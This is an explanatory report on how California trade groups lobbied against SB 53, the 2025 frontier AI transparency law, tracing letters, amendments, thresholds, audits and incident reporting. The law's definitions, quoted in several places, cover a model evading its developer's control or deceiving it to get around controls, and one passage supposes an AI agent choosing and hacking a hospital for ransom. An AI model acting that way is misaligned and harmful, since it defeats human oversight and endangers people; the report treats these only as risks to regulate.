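# The tech trade-group campaign against California's SB 53, 2025

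## The bill, the trade groups and the sequence of letters

California Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

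Between July and September 2025, while the bill was before the State Assembly, technology and business trade associations wrote letters against it. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) sent two joint letters saying they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it. Other groups, including the Chamber of Progress, wrote separately and opposed it outright. The bill became narrower over those months, in some places in ways the groups had requested.

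The Legislature did not change the bill's text after September 5, 2025, so the definitions in that version are the ones in the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 11 hearing, sets them out. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on broad data, with general-purpose output and a wide range of possible tasks. It is a *frontier model* if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, mainly to publish a *frontier AI framework* that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Earlier drafts called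 this document a safety and security protocol.

*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only three kinds of incident count:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
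- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers loss of control of a model, or a breach of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), if either causes death or injury. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

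### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047 in 2024, went a good deal further than SB 53 and covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the earlier of the committee's two analyses, before training a model a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the whole model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model. Fines for harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for repeat offences.

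On September 6, 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 on behalf of itself and 13 other organisations, including CCIA, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. "There was no fixing this bill", the signatories wrote. Their main objection was that a developer would be liable for what other people did with modified copies of its model. They also objected to the shutdown and customer-screening rules, and to the use of computing power and cost as a proxy for danger. They said they would support an executive order or a bill the following year, possibly one that built on the federal AI Safety Institute's standards.

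Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if it was based on evidence.

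To gather such evidence, Newsom set up an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The final report, published on June 17, 2025, endorsed no particular bill, as Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* acknowledges. It recommended a "trust, but verify" policy of public information about safety practices, incident reporting, outside assessment and whistleblower protection. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted that Li had lobbied against SB 1047 and described the close resemblance between the draft report's principles and that bill as surprising. Both sides quoted the report constantly in the dispute over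 SB 53. The bill's sponsors presented it as putting the report into law, while the trade groups used their joint letters to list where they thought it departed from the report.

### From a whistleblower bill to a transparency bill

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the March 27 text, describes two parts. One protected employees of AI developers who reported a "critical risk" or false statements about how that risk was managed. The other set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The bill defined a "developer" as anyone who had trained a foundation model with at least $100 million worth of computing. The analysis reports that the committee had received no opposition.

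In the best-known vote on SB 53, the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on May 28. The Senate had last amended the text on May 23, and the safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports all came later. Both Assembly committee analyses print the 37 to 0 count on their first page, but they analyze a version the senators had not seen when they voted. MultiState wrote in July that the bill had passed "under its previous language", and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) attributes the enactment of the transparency act to the Assembly's amendments. The May vote therefore does not show that the Senate unanimously backed transparency rules. Senators first voted on those rules in September, when eight voted no.

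Wiener amended the bill on July 8, three weeks after the Working Group reported. The new text required any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. Unlike SB 1047, it created no new liability for harm that a model causes. Wiener called the language "a working draft" and asked for comments, which is some reason to think he would have changed it even if the trade groups had not written.

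On July 16 the Assembly privacy committee and Wiener agreed on further changes that mostly added to the bill, including yearly independent audits from 2030 and a scale of fines up to $10 million. They also exempted developers with revenue of $100 million or less. The September 5 text dropped the audits, capped fines at $1 million and ended the Attorney General's power to redefine who falls under the law. It also required frontier developers below the revenue threshold, now $500 million, to publish a basic report of their own.

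### Who wrote, and for whom

CalChamber is California's general business lobby, with members far outside technology. TechNet is a national network of technology executives, and CCIA represents computer, communications and internet companies. All three had signed the 2024 veto request. The Insights Association, which represents market research firms, took the same "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53.

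The outright opponents were a looser set, and they did not write together:

- **Chamber of Progress:** a technology industry association that describes its aim as a more inclusive society in which everyone benefits from technological advances.
- **Silicon Valley Leadership Group:** an association of Bay Area employers.
- **Business Software Alliance (BSA):** the voice of companies that sell software to other businesses.
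- **Consumer Technology Association (CTA):** the consumer electronics industry's association, which runs the CES trade show.

The Los Angeles County Business Federation was also on the opposition list by September. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) is on neither of the privacy committee's lists.

It is less clear which AI developers belonged to these groups. The Business Software Alliance (2025) listed its 40 member companies in its letter, including OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or Anthropic. The committee's lists record positions, not members, so they do not show whether Anthropic, which supported the bill, belonged to one of the other associations that opposed it. Members also did not necessarily agree with their association's position. The first joint letter has a heading about "competing viewpoints in industry", which suggests that the signatories' members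 did not all want the same bill.

The large companies mostly stayed silent under their own names. At the September 11 hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms were taking no position. He answered, "I can't speak for them," and pointed out that they had not come, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

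Anthropic was the exception, and its lobbyist spoke for the bill that day. In its letter, the company said SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other frontier companies already followed, though it would have preferred a federal law. The bill's sponsors, which in Sacramento are outside groups that back a bill and work with its author, were the Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action and Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group. Other supporters included Common Sense Media, the University of California, the service workers' union SEIU California, the state labor federation and several AI safety organisations, including Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

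### How a position letter works

A group that wants its position on record writes to the bill's author or to the chair of the committee that will hear the bill next. The joint letters went to Wiener. BSA's letter, with "OPPOSE" in the subject line, went to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Before each hearing, committee staff write an analysis for the members that explains the bill, lists the groups for and against it, and often reprints their arguments at length. The July 16 analysis gave about five pages to the first joint letter.

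A letter has most of its effect through the staff analysis, because hearings leave little time for testimony. On September 11, each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber spoke for less than two minutes. She said the group still opposed the bill unless it was amended, referred members to the letter, and thanked the staff for including its concerns in the analysis at short notice. TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress then said they agreed with her.

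The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists "oppose" and "oppose unless amended" as separate positions. Either kind of letter may suggest improvements. The Chamber of Progress, for instance, recommended deciding coverage by a model's capabilities and uses. But a group that opposes a bill "unless amended" is signaling that it may drop its opposition if the author makes the changes. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA took this position on SB 53, a clear softening from 2024, when they had called SB 1047 beyond repair. In their second letter they thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but continued to oppose the bill.

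The Senate's floor analysis, dated the night before the final vote, does not separate the two positions. It lists CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA together with BSA and CTA and omits the Chamber of Progress, but then prints that group's July letter as the argument against the bill. By then the Assembly had rewritten much of what the letter criticised. One provision it criticised, a $100 million computing-cost test, was no longer in the bill when the group wrote the letter.

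### Timeline

The votes and amendment dates below come from LegiScan's record of the bill's history, *CA SB53* (2025). It gives the July 16 committee vote as 10-0 in one place and 9-0 in another; the Assembly's analyses give 10-0. Two letters have no exact date. The Chamber of Progress letter responds to the July 8 text and was in print by July 16. The second joint letter discusses the September 5 text and was in print by September 11.

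| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 28 | Senate passes the whistleblower and CalCompute version, 37-0 |
| July 8 | Wiener turns SB 53 into a transparency bill |
| About July 12 | First joint letter from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet: oppose unless amended |
| July 8–16 | Chamber of Progress letter: oppose |
| July 16 | Assembly privacy committee passes the bill with amendments, 10-0 |
| August 12 | CTA letter: oppose |
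| August 20 | Appropriations Committee puts the bill on its suspense file, where costly bills wait for a decision |
| August 21 | BSA letter: oppose |
| August 29 | Appropriations Committee passes the bill with amendments, 11-1 |
| September 2 | Those amendments enter the text |
| September 5 | Assembly narrows the bill on the floor, which sends it back to the privacy committee |
| September 5–11 | Second joint letter: still oppose unless amended |
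| September 11 | Privacy committee hears the bill again and passes it, 12-1 |
| September 12 | Assembly passes the bill, 59-7 |
| September 13 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's version, 29-8 |
| September 29 | Newsom signs |

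## The dispute over which developers and which risks the law covers

In joint letters, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet asked Wiener to change the scope of SB 53 in four ways. They wanted the bill to regulate models by their risk instead of by the size of the developer, and they wanted the Attorney General to have no power to redefine who the law covers. They also asked for a narrower definition of catastrophic risk and a clear statement that the original developer is not responsible for models that other people modify. Wiener agreed to the change on the Attorney General and to much of what they wanted on the definition. The bill moved further from their position on company size, and they got very little on modified models.

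### Model risk or developer size

Despite its term "large developer", the July 8 text had no revenue test, only the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. (The July 16 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes it as operations "per second", which would be a measure of hardware speed. The bill has no such wording.)

In their July letter the three groups argued that this made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because a very large model may be harmless while a smaller one is dangerous. They cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, as an example. They predicted that a threshold based on a fixed number of operations would soon be out of date, and warned Wiener against using training cost, as SB 1047 had done. They wanted the bill to focus on models with capabilities advanced enough to pose new and severe risks, and suggested that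 it might anticipate national or international benchmarks for measuring those capabilities.

The July 16 amendments added the $100 million revenue test. The committee justified the test by citing the Working Group, which had called computing power an imperfect measure on its own, and noted that Anthropic had recently used the same revenue figure in a transparency proposal. The September 5 text raised the figure to $500 million.

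The September 11 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists that increase among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", although the joint letters had asked for the reverse. The closest objection in the other letters is the Chamber of Progress's complaint about paperwork for startups and smaller companies. But by Wiener's own account, developers that reach 10^26 FLOP spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so the revenue test helps only unusual startups with a lot of capital and modest sales.

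The second joint letter described the new text as covering models above 10^26 FLOP "but only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. That is wrong. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in an archive of AI legislation, shows two tiers. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must:

- publish a short transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model;
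- report critical safety incidents to the state;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower protections also apply to both tiers. Only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, summarise their risk assessments in their transparency reports, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

Still, the groups were close to right in practice. The short report covers seven items, none of which concerns danger: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The committee's account of the penalties mentions only large frontier developers, so the lower tier has duties but no fine for ignoring them. A developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP has no duties, however much it earns.

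The groups won one point on which models the law covers. The July 8 text applied to all of a large developer's foundation models and required the developer to explain why it left any of them out of its safety protocol. The groups objected to that burden. The September 5 text applies only to frontier models.

#### What the Working Group wrote about thresholds

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the Working Group's final report, calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because small entities such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The September letter quotes this passage accurately but omits a sentence from the middle saying that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might also count as small by conventional measures such as head count. Part of the worry, then, was that a size test would miss the leading AI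 companies, but a revenue test is much less likely to do so than a head-count test. According to the passage, size tests may also cover big companies that are only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids this because its revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

The letters also leave out a recommendation from earlier in the same chapter. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to choose a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. They wrote that exempting small businesses by head count or revenue "may be appropriate" where the purpose is to encourage startups, which was the committee's stated purpose.

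The Working Group also did not think the trade groups' alternative, thresholds based on risk evaluations, was ready. It considered such thresholds promising, but a developer can only run the evaluations once the model exists, and experts had not settled which ones to trust. Developers can, by contrast, estimate training compute in advance. The Working Group advised against using compute alone and said to treat it, if at all, as "an initial filter" for finding developers that deserve a closer look. The July letter quotes that advice fairly. The final law partly follows it. Compute alone triggers the lighter duties, while the heavier ones also depend on a developer's revenue, which does not indicate how dangerous its models are.

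LawAI, a legal research institute, had agreed in its comments on the Working Group's draft that compute thresholds, combined with other metrics, were preferable to developer-level thresholds. That view supports the trade groups' opposition to the revenue test but contradicts their position on compute.

#### What DeepSeek shows

DeepSeek is a better argument against the compute threshold than against the revenue test. The company built R1 on V3, which, according to its technical report, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. SB 53 would not have covered V3 even without a revenue test. To cover it, the Legislature would have had to lower the threshold substantially or measure capability directly.

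Three of the Working Group's eight examples of frontier models in March 2025 came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent are enormous businesses, so a foreign developer is not necessarily a small one, although the letters' only example is both. Alibaba's model, QwQ-32B, has only about 32 billion parameters. The groups were right that a developer can get close to the frontier with far less computing than 10^26 FLOP, but their letters contain no evidence that such models could contribute to 50 deaths. In the law's findings, the Legislature said that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future" and that more legislation may then be needed.

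#### The objection to a cost threshold

In July, the Chamber of Progress attacked an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that was no longer in the bill. The group seems to have worked partly from an earlier text. Its complaint that the threshold decided "eligibility for protections" better fits the March whistleblower bill, and it quoted the phrase "materially likely" from the definition of catastrophic risk, but the July 8 definition did not contain that phrase.

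The Consumer Technology Association (2025) repeated the objection on August 12, complaining of "the arbitrary nature of measuring compute capability by cost". By then the bill contained a $100 million figure, but it was for annual revenue. Both groups could have made a fair case against the 10^26 FLOP threshold instead.

The Business Software Alliance argued instead that the law should regulate high-risk uses, because the same foundation model may help run critical infrastructure or suggest a recipe. It added that business customers often have in-house experts and governance policies that private users lack. Its position fits Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored where a system was used. It fits less well with the joint letters, which also argued that SB 53 measured the wrong thing but asked for a test of what a model can do.

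### Who may change the definition

The July 8 text allowed the Attorney General, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, to adopt regulations that redefined "large developer". The committee said the threshold might need updating because a dangerous model will take less computing to build as training becomes more efficient.

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet accepted that the law would need to adapt, but wrote that the Attorney General should "by no means" have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who is subject to it. They thought the Legislature should decide this, and doubted that an office without AI expertise should. They also noted that the bill allowed yearly updates but did not require them, so the Attorney General could instead review the evidence every five years.

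The bill limited how the Attorney General could redefine which developers it covered, so "unfettered" was an exaggeration. The Attorney General had to consider thresholds in federal and international rules, consult industry and academics, and prefer definitions that developers could apply in advance and outsiders could verify. The new definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. Supporters led by the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that the Working Group had asked for this kind of mechanism, which could change the metric as well as the numerical threshold.

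The final law gives the groups what they wanted. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and send recommendations to the Legislature, with the first due by January 1, 2027. Only a new statute can change the definitions. The yearly review is now compulsory, which also addresses the groups' complaint about timing.

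The drawback is that a recommended change to the thresholds needs a bill, a vote in each house and the governor's signature, so the thresholds can't be updated quickly or easily. Bommasani and colleagues wanted thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated", and LawAI thought that quick, regular and easy updating should be a core consideration in designing them.

The amendment also removed the Attorney General's duty to report risks from less well-resourced developers. Under the July 8 text, if the office found that these developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, it had to report this promptly to the Legislature with a proposal for dealing with it. The groups had criticised this duty as too weak, but they might have been expected to defend it because it was the only part of the bill aimed at the small, dangerous models they repeatedly raised concerns about. The Department of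 Technology's instructions contain no equivalent. They direct the department to focus on frontier models and, for the upper tier, on well-resourced developers.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Much of this argument depended on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. If a search engine gives a would-be attacker the same help, the model's marginal risk is close to zero, even if its answer looks alarming. The Working Group recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, and the July joint letter called it "critical" that SB 53 do the same.

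The groups argued that the July 8 definitions failed the test. Catastrophic risk depended on a separate term, "dangerous capability", which included the ability to "assist in a cyberattack", something plenty of ordinary software can do. They also complained that the bill used three overlapping terms (catastrophic risk, dangerous capability and critical safety incident). They found it contradictory and too broad to count harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The Business Software Alliance later added that "materially contribute" might be impossible to determine and that developers had no measurable standard to test against.

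In reply to the argument about marginal risk, the committee wrote that each listed capability used to require expert knowledge. A search engine might lead someone to facts about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can put those facts together and guide the person through making a pathogen. This is a good answer for weapons but a weaker one for the phrase "assist in a cyberattack", which sets no minimum level of help.

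The definition changed as follows:

| Element | July 8 text | September 5 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm over $1 billion | Damage to "rights in money or property" | Damage to or loss of property, not counting lost equity value |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The same |
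| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | With "limited human intervention" | With no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer or user | The same |
| Exemptions | None | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

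In one change that went against the trade groups, the July 16 amendments broadened the definition by halving the casualty threshold. Most of the narrowing came late. The definitions that the Business Software Alliance quoted on August 21 still included "dangerous capability", assistance with cyberattacks, and schemes and courses of conduct. LegiScan records only two later sets of amendments, on September 2 and 5.

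Whether the law covers a ransomware attack can depend on its wording. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to write malicious code and find weak points in a hospital network, then locks the computers and demands payment, and more than 50 patients die or are seriously injured. The July 8 text would cover this type of attack because the model assisted in it, but only if deaths and serious injuries exceeded its higher threshold of 100. If the criminal attacked twenty hospitals over a month, the developer might have had to add up the harm from all of them as one scheme.

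Under the September 5 text, the risk of the same attack is not a "catastrophic risk", however much harm it causes, so the developer's framework need not address it. A human directed the attack, so the model did not carry out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight. The model also did not help with a listed weapon or evade anyone's control.

If the criminal instead gives an AI agent a general instruction and does nothing more, and the agent chooses the hospital, breaks in and negotiates the ransom by itself, the attack probably does count, provided one incident causes enough harm. But the law does not define "meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and a lawyer could argue that the first instruction was enough.

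This cut goes further than a focus on marginal risk requires. A model that lets a novice carry out an expert-level cyberattack adds a great deal of danger, even if the novice directs the attack. The law applies this reasoning to biological weapons, where a human user is expected, but not to cyberattacks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did not update its explanation to reflect the cut, and its September analysis still gives a model's ability to write malware as an example of what the definition is meant to cover.

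The exemption for public information is closer to the Working Group's idea. It covers a model's output if the information is already accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Without that limit, a developer could claim the exemption by showing that a rival's chatbot gives similar information.

The July letter had proposed excluding six things from the definition. Three became exemptions: publicly available data, contributions that are not material, and what the letter calls "federation operation", presumably a slip for federal operations. The definition also dropped a fourth, cyber threats, except for attacks that a model carries out on its own. The law still covers the other two, blackmail and theft by deception, when no human meaningfully supervises the model.

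### Models that other people modify

Companies often adapt someone else's model by training it further on their own data (*fine-tuning*) or building it into other software. With an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the weights, anyone can do this without asking, and the developer may never find out. The July letter argued that developers could not feasibly report incidents involving systems they did not control, and should not be liable for other people's changes. In September the groups proposed that a frontier developer's obligations should not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified.

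The trade groups had some support from the Working Group. In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that addressing modified models is essential for proportionality, and that policymakers may want to give the initial developer and a later modifier different obligations. They did not say that the initial developer should have no obligations.

There is also a good argument against the groups' rule. A developer chooses whether to release a model whose safeguards anyone can strip out in an afternoon, and a safety framework that ignored that choice would omit a major risk. The law allows for this concern because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or combine with other software, and catastrophic risk includes risk from deployment.

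Wiener did not adopt the rule. The law exempts harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", but only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The main definition already requires a material contribution, so the exemption adds little beyond reassurance. The committee had made a similar small allowance in July. It added a duty to disclose whether a developer could shut its model down, but limited the duty to models under the developer's control because nobody can recall published weights. The final text dropped that duty.

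A less noticeable change in wording does help the original developer. The law's total for the computing used to train a model includes later fine-tuning that "the developer applies", whereas the July 16 version included fine-tuning without specifying who did it. Fine-tuning by others therefore should not push the original developer over the threshold.

The law leaves unclear who must report an incident that involves a modified copy of a model. A frontier developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but the law does not say whether a copy that someone else has retrained is still one of "its" models. The person who retrained it probably has no duty to report, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on the model, and fine-tuning normally takes a tiny fraction of that. If the copy no longer counts as the original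 developer's model either, nobody has to report. The groups were right that the bill needed to settle this, but their own proposal would have ensured that nobody had to report such incidents.

| Demand | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate model risk, not developer size | Light duties above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Refused: the bill gained a revenue test, though it now covers only frontier models |
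| No power for the Attorney General to redefine coverage | Department of Technology recommends changes; Legislature decides | Granted |
| Narrow "catastrophic risk" | Single incidents only; no cyberattacks under human direction; three exemptions | Largely granted, but the casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 |
| No responsibility for models that others modify | Exempts only harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Largely refused |

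## The dispute over disclosure, audits, incident reports, whistleblowers and fines

The September 5 text kept nearly every kind of duty in the earlier versions but required less under each one, mostly in ways the trade groups had suggested. It dropped only one major duty entirely, the yearly independent audit. The highest possible fine also fell, but the ceiling for minor violations rose, and the groups lost a grace period that they had partly won in July.

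### What developers must publish

The July 8 text required a developer to describe nine matters "in specific detail" in a safety and security protocol. These included how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, whether outsiders could reproduce its assessments, and how it protects unreleased model weights. The transparency report on each new model had to include the results of the developer's risk assessments.

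In their July letter, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet argued that a published protocol could tie a developer to outdated methods. The objection is weak because a developer could change its protocol at any time, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

They also argued that so much detail would help attackers. They wrote that describing how a company protects its model weights was "almost akin to a bank" posting online where its cameras are, what its guards do and how often it empties the vault. They quoted the Working Group's advice that developers can publish general details about risks but should be careful with specific vulnerabilities. The Business Software Alliance similarly warned of "a roadmap for bad actors" in its August letter, *Senate Bill 53* (2025).

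But the July 8 text let developers redact whatever was necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The groups' better argument was about efficiency, since there is little point in making a company write a detailed security plan and then redact most of it.

The bill's sponsors wrote that it set no technical standards and required little beyond what large developers already did voluntarily. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that model cards, the documents developers publish with new models, vary so much in detail that some models can wrongly appear safer than others. In September, Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

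The signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), instead requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" ten matters. The developer no longer has to say whether outsiders could reproduce its assessments. It must describe its internal governance and its use of national and international standards, and the law requires a yearly review.

The law also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and a failure to do so can bring a fine. A developer that promises to run a named test before every release can be fined for skipping it, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is probably too vague to break. The looser wording of the final text makes it easier for a developer to satisfy the law with a promise that vague.

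The three groups wanted to replace the transparency report with model cards that included a high-level summary of evaluations and any third-party involvement. They got most of this. A large frontier developer must summarize its risk assessments and their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. A model card with this information counts as the report.

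The bill lost two useful disclosure requirements. Under the July 8 text, a developer would have had to publish how much access outside evaluators had before release, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could tell the public or the government. It would also have had to explain any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk, and the July 16 amendments extended this to every release. The sponsors had said the requirement to explain release decisions came from the Working Group's call for openness about *safety cases*, the arguments developers use to justify their safety decisions.

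#### Redactions and internal use

The redaction rules barely changed. In July the three groups asked for permission to redact other confidential or proprietary information. In September they objected to any requirement to justify redactions, and said it would be better not to require the disclosure of sensitive information. The Chamber of Progress had warned that even a description of the redacted material could reveal business strategies or vulnerabilities.

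The law largely addresses that warning, because a developer must describe and justify a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows. Without a justification, readers could not tell whether a company had removed a security procedure or an embarrassing test result. The developer must keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, but SB 53 sets up no procedure for this.

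The groups gained more on models that developers use internally, including unreleased ones. The July 8 text required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The committee considered the requirement especially important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. Under the final text, large frontier developers instead send summaries of these assessments to Cal OES in confidence.

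In their September letter, the groups called reporting every three months unnecessary and asked for "ironclad safeguards" against spies and criminals. Three months is the default, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The groups again cited the Working Group's advice on specific vulnerabilities, but that passage is about what developers should make public, so it supports the move to confidential summaries.

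The California Legislature expressly allowed Cal OES to pass incident reports to lawmakers and the governor, and required a yearly anonymized report on them. It made no similar provision for the internal-use summaries, so outside experts will have no chance to check them.

### Independent audits

The bill contained no audit requirement when CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet sent their first letter, but the committee added one four days later. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary. The clarity check would have been a good remedy for vague promises, which the final text makes easier to make.

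The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It cited the Working Group's support for third-party assessment and noted that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill, required audits. The committee acknowledged that AI auditing was immature, but thought a firm requirement and four years to prepare would help a market for audits develop.

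On August 12 the Consumer Technology Association told Newsom that the feasibility, scope and privacy risks of audits had been among the problems with SB 1047. It took their addition to SB 53 as a sign that the bill had "moved in the wrong direction". The Business Software Alliance gave a fuller argument nine days later:

- Companies had few established ways to choose a competent auditor, and auditors had no agreed standards to apply.
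- Auditors might need access to trade secrets, personal data or the AI system itself.
- Even a delay until 2030 might not give the field enough time to mature.

It recommended internal impact assessments and the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

The lack of standards would be a serious problem for an audit of whether a model is safe, but SB 53 asked for an easier audit of whether a company had followed its own protocol. If a protocol promises a particular test before release, an auditor can check whether the company ran it. The alliance also exaggerated when it wrote that the bill offered "no protection" for trade secrets in the auditor's summary. The July 16 amendments exempted the summaries from public records requests and barred the Attorney General from revealing trade secrets in the yearly report. The alliance's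 concern about giving outsiders access to the systems is harder to answer.

The committee's use of the Working Group's report is also open to question. Bommasani and colleagues valued third-party evaluation partly because thousands of people could take part and evaluators could be free of commercial ties to developers. An auditor hired by the developer has such a tie, so the report supports outside scrutiny in general more clearly than it supports this kind of audit.

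By September 5 the bill no longer required audits. A developer's framework must still describe its approach to using third parties, and its transparency report must state how far they were involved, but a developer that used none can say so. In July, the committee's staff had written that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification". In their September analysis, they reused a July sentence saying the bill would give "insight and scrutiny" into a model's development, but changed the phrase to "some insight and scrutiny".

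### Which incidents developers must report

The definition of a critical safety incident narrowed as follows:

| Event | July 8 text | September 5 text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of model weights | Always reportable | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable, but "catastrophic risk" is narrower |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or financial damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
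| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test | Always reportable | Only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July 16 amendments briefly added a fifth type of incident, in which a model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time.

Under the broad version of the reporting requirement, a developer would have had to report a clerical error that temporarily gave an employee access to a model's weights, even if the employee changed nothing. The Business Software Alliance gave this example and reasonably worried that such reports would bury the important ones.

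The September 5 text solves that problem but goes much too far. If a foreign intelligence service steals a complete frontier model, the developer need not report the theft unless someone dies or is injured as a result. By then it may be too late to respond, and the developer may never learn that the stolen model was involved. Exempting harmless accidents would have been enough to deal with the clerical error.

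Deception by a model is now the only listed event that can require a report before any harm occurs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the system as a way to identify potential harms before they become catastrophes.

#### The 15-day deadline

Under the July 8 text, developers had 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and that deadline still applies. The July 16 amendments added a 24-hour deadline for telling an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's bill allowed 72 hours for all incidents.

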